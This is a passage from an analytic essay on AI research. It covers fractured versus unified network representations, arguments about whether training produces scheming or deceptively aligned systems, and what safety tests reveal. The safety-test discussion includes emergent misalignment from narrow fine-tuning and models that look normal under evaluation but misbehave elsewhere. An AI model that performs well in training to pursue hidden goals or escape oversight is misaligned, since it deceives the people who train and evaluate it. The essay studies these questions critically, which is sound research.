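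Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and the site produced mutated offspring. One line of descent led to a roughly symmetric skull. The researchers converted the skull network into standard layers and gave a copy random weights. They then trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two skulls look identical.

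The inputs are pixels, so the researchers could also draw each neuron's output as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and the network has only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has many more, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the final layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time, as in the absolute-value example. In the bred network, changing single weights widened the mouth or closed an eye. In the trained network, it distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry.

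One possible objection is that the trained network might represent symmetry in combinations of neurons, so that no single neuron looks symmetric. Kumar and colleagues answer this by examining the main combinations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways. This is a good answer, although the comparison depends mostly on judging pictures by eye.

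The experiment shows that very different mechanisms can produce the same output, but the cause of the difference is less clear. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. In a 2011 study, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce finished Picbreeder pictures directly and got larger networks than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models replaced the visitors. Its skull network was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or eyes.

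The Picbreeder visitors may also have selected for the property the weight test measures. They chose among mutated offspring, so a network whose mutations produced attractive variations was more likely to have descendants. Training by gradient descent applied no such pressure, since the network only had to reproduce one picture.

### Fracture in large models

Kumar and colleagues accept that a language model, which learns from a vast range of examples, might develop the unified internal structure that a network trained on a single picture lacks. Their case that large models are fractured rests largely on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials of the same sum with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o, a later model, could replace every other number in a list but failed when the list contained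 words.

Kumar and colleagues call the GPT-3 result clear evidence that the model uses separate procedures to add in different contexts. But a model with a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if it misread the numbers in sentences about birds, so wrong answers are weak evidence that a model is fractured. GPT-4 gets both sums right, and they point out that right answers don't prove a model is unified either, since the network trained to draw the skull also produced a perfect image.

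Studies of models' internals are more useful. Kumar and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the sum is around 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together these give 95. The two parts do different jobs, so the method is unusual but not clearly fractured. A network that predicts moves in the board game Othello is a clearer example of fracture. Researchers found that it had learned many rules for particular squares instead of general rules for the whole board.

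There is also direct evidence of unity in a larger model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the work on fracture, acknowledges that the more striking evidence of fracture comes from older or smaller models. Both points count against the idea that ordinary training always leaves a network fractured, although unified addition does not imply that a model's other abilities are unified.

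Fracture would matter in practice if it made networks harder to train. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks with identical outputs, one from Picbreeder and one trained, and argues that unified networks forget less when they learn something new.

### One algorithm for addition, or two

Modular addition is a good test of unity because mathematicians understand it completely and researchers can examine the whole network that learns it. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3 because the count restarts after 12. Networks that learn it usually arrange the numbers in a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across many studies.

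In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that a small transformer solved the task by adding the angles of the two numbers on the circle. This requires multiplication, since

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, named this method the Clock and reported that some networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 1.5, and the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 7.5. Both pairs add up to 3, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify the line, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication.

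The difference seemed to depend on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. Networks with adjustable attention appeared to learn the Clock, while those with fixed attention appeared to learn the Pizza. This was a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the two methods as versions of one. They compare this shared method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, and several leave 3 when divided by 4, but only 11 does both.

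The networks narrow down the answer with waves around the circle. Suppose there are 59 numbers. A wave that completes one cycle gives the right answer a score of 1 and the next number 0.994, which barely separates them. A wave with 20 cycles gives the right answer 1 again but the next number −0.53, so adding the two waves gives totals of 2 and 0.46. The number three places away still totals 1.94, so the network needs more waves to rule it out. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. They observed this growth in both kinds of transformer and in plain networks without attention.

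They accept that very different circuits can carry out this method, just as programmers can implement one search algorithm with different data structures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this weak universality, meaning that networks share an algorithm but may represent it differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the representations are also nearly the same. In both the Clock and the Pizza network published by Zhong's group, they found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons that shared a wave, and that the points formed the filled disc expected of the Pizza. In hundreds of other networks of both types, neurons usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal or close, which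 Zhong's group had treated as a mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

### Whether the unity was discovered

Any two networks that do the same task are alike under a loose enough description. "It computes a + b" is true of a network that uses the Clock algorithm, one that uses the Pizza algorithm, and a table that lists every answer. A unifying description is therefore informative only if a network could do the task without fitting it.

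The description by McCracken and colleagues passes this test because it excludes the table and predicts how the number of waves will grow. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the step that turns each number into a vector) are an exception. They learn about half as many waves as there are numbers, or 29 for 59 numbers, which is far more than the logarithmic recipe requires. Their neurons still compute waves, so they count as the same as other networks if we compare neurons, but not if we compare the number of waves. The unity in this case depends partly on which description we choose.

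The finding about the Clock is closer to a discovery, since the points could have formed a ring instead of a disc. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors first. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. They count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. That standard is loose, since it would also admit a projection that discarded the second number and was therefore useless for addition. Their better evidence is that later layers compute the answer from both shapes in the same way.

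Not all researchers have adopted the unified account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that their results cover only modular addition.

### One direction or circuit per concept

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. They often assume that a network represents each concept as one direction in the space of its internal vectors and handles each subtask with one small circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses four hypotheses that motivate much of this work and concludes that each holds in some settings and fails in others.

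Some researchers don't take the assumption literally. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* explains that when researchers talk about "the" feature for pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, they are grouping several slightly different representations that play roughly the same role. Researchers who use the assumption this way follow Kant's advice to look for a single power behind many, but they need not believe one exists.

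Finding a direction that separates examples of a concept from other examples is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. The straight cuts in the fish counter's square had a VC dimension of 3, and flat cuts in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a flat cut can separate almost any 4,097 of these vectors, however they are labeled. A researcher who finds a direction that sorts 1,000 sentences perfectly has learned nothing until it also sorts new sentences. Even then, the network may not use that direction, so the researcher should change the vector along it and check whether the output changes as expected.

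Failing to find a direction proves little either, because the researcher may have searched the wrong layer or used too few examples. If repeated searches fail, the assumption is unhelpful for that concept, but it could still be true.

To refute the claim that networks represent each concept as a single direction, researchers need positive evidence of a structure that the claim rules out. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A line would have to put one day first and another last, although Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. If changing the position along either dimension of the circle changes the model's answers about days, then one direction is not enough for that concept. The representation may still be unified, because the model could use the same circle to answer every question about days.

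The assumption of one circuit per subtask needs a different test. Suppose a researcher asks Llama which month comes four months after August. The right answer is December. The researcher could replace the internal state that represents "four" with the one that represents "six" in a question about weekdays. If the answer changes to February, the two kinds of question share at least their representation of numbers. If it doesn't, the copying may have gone wrong, so the researcher should also copy "six" from another question about months. If only that copy works, the model represents the same number differently in the two contexts. The researcher could then disable the circuits that add months and see whether the model can still add weekdays, and vice versa. If each ability survives the loss of the other, the assumption of a single addition circuit is false for that model.

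## Simplicity arguments about the goals that training produces

Researchers can look for an addition circuit because they know what addition is and can check the answers. A system's goals are much harder to look for, and it may not have any in a strict sense. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict goals from the training process, which they argue favours simple solutions. A system with a simple goal of its own, which performs well in training only because that serves the goal, might be simpler than a system with the goal its developers intended.

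### The argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers trained systems that search through possible actions for those that score well on an internal objective. It argues that a simplicity bias makes such systems more likely, because a search procedure can be short. Listing every turn through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze may take far fewer.

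A trained system's internal objective may differ from the one that training rewards. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, over two training episodes and three later ones. If the agent heads for B during training, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this second case deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends beyond the next change to the weights, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will eventually stop changing the system.

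Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "scheming" for performing well in training in order to gain power later. He gives a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced an advanced, goal-directed system that understood its own situation. The simplicity argument, which he examines but gives little independent weight, runs roughly as follows:

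1. Among systems that perform well in training, training favours simple ones.
2. If performing well is a good way to gain power later, a capable system with almost any long-term goal will perform well.
3. A system that performs well without this motive needs a more specific goal, such as the one its developers intended.
4. The simplest of the many long-term goals is probably simpler than any of these specific goals.
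5. So, other things being equal, training favours a system that has a simple long-term goal and performs well as a means to it.

Hubinger and colleagues add that a deceptive system can save space by working out from its surroundings what its developers want, instead of storing a full description of it. But they point out that a system whose goal is "do what the developers want" saves the same space without deceiving anyone. They suspect training would reach the deceptive system first, and describe their analysis as speculative.

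Even if the argument works, it covers only part of the claim that AI systems scheme. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) breaks that claim into several, including that a system has goals that differ from people's, tends to pursue them on its own, and hides them because it knows they differ. A simplicity bias bears most directly on which goals a system has. The argument assumes the rest by starting with a capable system that sees performing well as a route to power.

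### From simple functions to simple goals

The best evidence for the first premise, from Mingard and colleagues, is about functions from inputs to outputs, but the fourth premise is about goals, which would be parts of the mechanism that computes a function. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a bias towards simple functions is also a bias towards simple goals.

Carlsmith traces one such reason to a toy calculation by Hubinger, which adds up the complexity of a system's knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its goal. If the first two are the same in every candidate, the simplest system is the one with the simplest goal. But a schemer may need extra machinery, as Carlsmith himself points out, because it has to reason about the value of reward and watch for chances to escape. Suppose knowledge and search take a million bits, the intended goal takes 300 and a schemer's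 goal takes 20. If the schemer needs another 500 bits for working out when to behave well, it is more complicated than the system with the intended goal.

The ontological reading does not fill this gap. A simple world could explain why successful training methods favour simple hypotheses. But Carlsmith notes that this explanation does not apply to goals, because there is no correct goal for a simple one to match unless some strong form of moral realism is true.

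The methodological reading gives the argument even less support. Structural risk minimization gives guarantees about true error, but a schemer performs well on data like its training data, so a low true error cannot distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. A researcher can still follow Hubble's example and test the simplest account of a system's goal first, because it is easier to refute. This is a reasonable method, but it gives no reason to think the system has a simple goal. The first premise therefore has to be an empirical claim about what training does.

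### How large the effect might be

Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be tiny. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts, and knows at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Honesty then takes at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the network.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to look honest. The relevant difference is how many more parameters it takes to use one concept rather than another as a goal. If a network had 2⁵⁰ concepts, it could give each a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would then save about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the network's parameters.

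Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on how simplicity affects training, not just on the size of the network. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. Simplicity may matter because it frees parameters for tasks that earn reward, in which case saving 50 parameters in a trillion should make little difference. Or training may favour simplicity in addition to reward. In that case, if each extra bit halved the probability of a goal, roughly as Mingard and colleagues found for functions, a 50-bit saving would multiply a schemer's odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But 50 extra bits of machinery for scheming would cancel that advantage.

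Carlsmith also finds the argument's predictions about goals hard to believe. If training strongly favours simple goals and the order in which it finds them does not matter, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever long-term goal is simplest, even "maximize hydrogen". One could reply that concepts which matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would also make the intended goal more likely, since it matters a great deal in training.

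A strong simplicity bias would also give a system less reason to scheme, because performing well would not protect its goal if training kept replacing that goal with simpler ones. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage of having a simpler goal.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith gives more weight to a related argument that does not depend on simplicity. Many different goals would lead a system to scheme, and few would lead it to perform well without scheming, so most of the possible systems that perform well are schemers. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

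Carlsmith doubts the "strict" version of the counting argument, which treats every well-performing system as equally likely. Someone who prefers Mexican food will still eat it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training can also be very selective. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer and each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

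Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a new problem right, yet the trained network generalized. Networks can also represent functions that fit the examples but fail on new problems. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

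This is a decisive objection to treating all functions as equally likely. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that one can count settings of the weights instead. Suppose ten bits determine what a network does. If a rule requires particular values for only three of them, the other seven can take any values, so 2⁷ = 128 settings produce the rule. Only 2² = 4 settings produce a rule that fixes eight bits. This count favours simple functions, so it is compatible with networks generalizing.

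Another participant asked what the counting then adds. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its probability of landing heads are wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very probably right. The number of wrong guesses is irrelevant once we know how probable each one is, and the same holds for goals. The corrected argument survives Belrose and Pope's objection, but it is now a simplicity argument, so it is open to the same doubts about which bias training has and how strong that bias is.

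The same participant cited an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues as a sign that training can pick out the intended goal. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games fixed the problem. But that agent was far too limited to scheme. A capable schemer would go for the moved coin during training whatever its goal, so the same fix might not work on it.

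Belrose and Pope think their objection also defeats the hazy version. Its defenders answer that a guess made in ignorance can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If Bob goes golfing in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about how he spends his afternoons but very little about where he will eat. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

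Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it can escape. This is relevant evidence, but Teney and colleagues showed that the bias varies with the activation function. Language models also reverse their answers when someone adds the word "not" to a question, so a general preference for gradual change does not rule out sharp responses to small cues.

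They also construct a parallel simplicity argument for overfitting, in which a network could fit the training data and output a constant everywhere else. This parallel is weaker, because a program that gives correct sums on 992 randomly chosen problems and zero on the rest has to identify those problems, which takes about 18,000 bits. A program that adds correctly everywhere is much shorter. A schemer needs no such list, because it can use its general knowledge to judge whether it is safe to stop behaving well.

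Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability that scheming arises spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticisms are a good reason to reject the strict counting argument, but they do not support so low a number, because refuting an argument for expecting schemers does not provide a reason to rule them out.

### Whether goals are separate internal objects

Belrose and Pope's deeper objection also applies to the simplicity argument. They accuse people who worry about scheming of "goal realism", the view that a system's goal is a separate object that explains its behaviour. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a trained system has many habits that different situations activate, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, counting possible goals only counts ways to summarise behaviour. It also makes no sense to say that training inserts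 the simplest goal, because the system has no separate place for a goal.

They argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because a network that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its actual task and that a specialized network can do without. They also argue that a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the program might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not plot to abolish surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to score such a plot especially well.

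The example shows that we can find an objective inside a system without knowing what the system will do, but it does not rule out systems that have goals in the stronger sense. Defenders of the arguments about scheming point out that people have such goals. When someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there, the goal explains the booking better than a list of habits would. Whether advanced systems resemble the traveller or the hospital program is an empirical question, and we cannot answer it by appealing to a general preference for simple explanations.

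### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing what an agent does and choosing the simplest account of its goals also fails, so this method can't replace speculation about training. Their paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but the theorem applies to any agent.

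They describe an agent by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

Suppose an agent always picks A over B. At least three pairs are compatible with this behaviour:

| Reading | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
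|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants A | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest reward |
| Perfectly irrational, wants B | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Pick A whatever the rewards are |

More observations do not help. If the agent also picks B over C, each reading can still fit that choice. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces exactly that behaviour. This is true even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

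Preferring the simplest option, the usual remedy for such ambiguity, does little to decide between the rational and irrational readings when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Reversing the sign of the rewards and of the planner turns a program for the rational reading into a program for the irrational one. This takes only a few instructions in any reasonable programming language, so the two readings are almost equally simple. A realistic description of a person's desires and biases is also almost exactly as simple as its opposite.

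Simplicity may even favour the absurd readings. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour takes a million bits. A pair that explains the behaviour also produces it, so it cannot be much shorter. The reading in which the person wants nothing is close to this minimum, because it needs only the million bits and a few extra instructions. A sensible reading also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information, because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions. They offer this last step as a conjecture. They prove the claims about the opposite and absurd readings, but only for languages in which the necessary instructions are short.

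The theorem exposes a weakness in the argument about training. A bias towards simple systems applies to the goal and the planner together, so it need not produce a goal that is simple in any interesting sense. In the third reading, for example, the goal is as simple as possible, but the planner contains all the complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that to infer what an agent wants, we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These cannot come from observation alone. For example, if an agent chooses A and we assume that it usually picks what is better for it, we can conclude that it wants A. Many methods assume that people are rational apart from random errors, but this is too strong because people also make systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for weaker assumptions, and point out that people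 must already share some, since they often agree about what others want.

Observers can still predict behaviour despite the theorem. All three readings predict that the agent will pick A, so an observer who cares only about its choices can use whichever is most convenient. The choice of reading matters when someone acts on the inferred goal. An assistant trying to correct the agent's supposed irrationality would give it A on the first reading and B on the second.

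### Versions that do not mention goals

Some recent work avoids the problem by asking which behaviour training favours. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may settle on a simple but less aligned solution even if the intended behaviour is the only one that fits the data best. The argument draws on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe how learners trade accuracy against complexity. For a learner that follows Bayes's rule, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

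nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the intended behaviour has a loss of 0 and a complexity of 1,000, and a shortcut has a loss of 0.001 and a complexity of 500. With a million examples, the totals are about 13,800 and 7,900, so the learner favours the shortcut. With ten million, they are about 16,100 and 18,100, and it favours the intended behaviour.

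This version does not depend on a goal slot, and it uses quantities that researchers can try to estimate. But networks do not learn exactly by Bayes's rule, and the paper treats the theory as a proof of concept. This version also supports a weaker conclusion, because a shortcut might be a habit of flattering users, which is undesirable but involves no hidden plan.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that the outcome depends on the details of training. Several goals may fit the same rewards, and inductive biases determine which carries over to new situations. According to the paper, the route to deceptive alignment "ranges from very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

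The same bias can also support the opposite prediction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) considers the conjecture that the simplest fit to people's imperfect feedback is the behaviour they intended, in which case a simplicity bias would correct some of their errors. This is plausible for random errors. If raters make 300 random mistakes in 10,000 judgements, a system that reproduces them needs about 1,900 more bits than one that behaves as intended, because it has to record where the mistakes are. But if the raters consistently prefer answers that flatter them, one short rule captures all those errors, and a simplicity bias would do little to correct them.

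## What safety test results show about a system's dispositions

Researchers who cannot work out a system's goals from its training can still test how it behaves. In a safety evaluation, testers put the system in a sample of situations and count how often it does something harmful. To draw a conclusion about the system from that count, they have to assume that it behaves much the same way in other situations.

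Suppose a system does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing them all. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But this holds only for situations like those tested, just as the fish counter's guarantees hold only for pictures from the same source. If 10% of actual use involves situations the tests left out, the system could fail in all of them, which would make its overall failure rate about 10%.

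The tester can avoid this conclusion by assuming that one disposition governs both kinds of situation, so that the limit of 0.3% applies to all use. A weaker assumption, that the failure rate in untested situations is at most ten times the limit for tested ones, puts the overall rate below about 0.6%. Either assumption pools two groups, as the engineer did with the two batches of wire. But the engineer could compare measurements from both batches, while the tester has no results from the untested situations. The 1,000 results therefore fit one disposition and two separate ones equally well.

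Repeating the same few tests makes the problem worse. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on humanlike misbehaviour by AI systems, points out that many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Suppose a researcher asks eight questions 125 times each and gets no harmful answers. If the system's behaviour depends mainly on the question, these 1,000 tests sample only eight cases. Even if the eight questions are a random sample, the researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 31% of such questions would provoke harmful answers.

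People make the same assumption when a test goes badly. A reader who concludes that a system is deceptive because it lied in one invented scenario has assumed that whatever produced the lie also operates elsewhere.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence for dispositions that cover many situations comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The flawed code alone does not explain the effect, because a copy trained on insecure code that users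 had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, did not become broadly misaligned.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Other researchers have since reproduced it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same effect in models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

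A model trained to give bad medical advice also learns to behave badly on other subjects. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why in a 2026 follow-up, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They could confine the bad behaviour to medical advice, but only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The general version was more efficient than this narrow one, meaning that it fitted the training examples better for a given size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights did less damage to the fit.

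In the fruit price example, gradient descent chose the perfect fit with the smallest weights. A similar preference here favours the broad disposition over the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning rate during training on risky financial advice. None of their variants fitted the advice as well while behaving clearly better on other questions, but they tested only one model and one data set. The broad disposition may also be easy to learn only because the model already had a general notion of harmful behaviour from earlier training. If so, the result would not extend to dispositions for which earlier training had provided no such basis.

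### How far the effect spreads

The broad effects of narrow fine-tuning can be uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned this way could score 73 for harmlessness on one question and 99, or almost perfectly harmless, on another.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this unevenness was related to how far a prompt was from the training examples. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Before the fine-tuning, they had used the original model's internal vectors to measure each prompt's distance from the centre of the training examples. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness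 was −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

They also tested whether a single internal direction accounts for the misalignment, as earlier work had suggested. In one model, the directions from training on medical and on financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut that rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. If both versions had acquired the same disposition and represented it in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

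Li and colleagues also deny that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' results varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, and the second model's correlation was almost the same after fine-tuning.

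The gradual decline with distance is also compatible with one disposition that is stronger in some situations than in others, as a shy person may talk more at home than at a party. Testers need to know whether results in one situation predict results in another. Distance from the harmful data predicts them fairly well on average, but testers can use it only if they know which data did the harm. Even then, individual examples differ in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

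*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that, after training meant to correct misalignment, a model can appear normal in standard evaluations and still be broadly misaligned in particular other contexts. This unevenness is more troublesome because standard evaluations can miss it, just as the tester could miss problems in the 10% of use left untested.

### Coherent preferences and forced choices

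In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for unity in language models' preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

One sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to predict the choices by giving every outcome an average utility and some random variation. For example, if the averages of two outcomes differ by one standard deviation of the difference, the model should pick the one with the higher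 average about 84% of the time. This method describes preferences across all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes with about 1,000 numbers. It predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

This is real unification, but it does not show that the ordering consists of values. A system that always chose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle either. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That suggests the ordering influences more than choices between two options, although the models were still answering questions, not acting. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a complete record of a system's choices would not determine what it wants.

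The paper claimed that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison between countries using two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries on a five-point scale that had one.

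Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias was largely a product of the question. The neutral answer could equally be a product of training, since developers have good reason to teach a model not to rank nationalities. A person who says they have no preference between tea and coffee may still take tea whenever they have to choose. The two results are compatible because each describes the model's behaviour in one kind of situation. Neither shows what GPT-4o would do if someone asked it to divide a medical budget between countries. The retest also covers only one of the paper's findings and does not address the scarcity of cycles among the 500 outcomes.

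Khan and colleagues found instability in other surveys too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion polls and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

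Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on a few cultural dimensions predicts its position on the rest. The predictions were close to chance, but so were those made from real countries' data, so this result does not show that models are any less unified than human cultures. The models' sensitivity to the order of the options is better evidence against stable values, since the content of the question stayed the same. But this evidence concerns opinion surveys, and Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower settings.

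### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that fails in the same way every time is easier to describe as having one disposition than a system that fails at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by splitting a system's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. It calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

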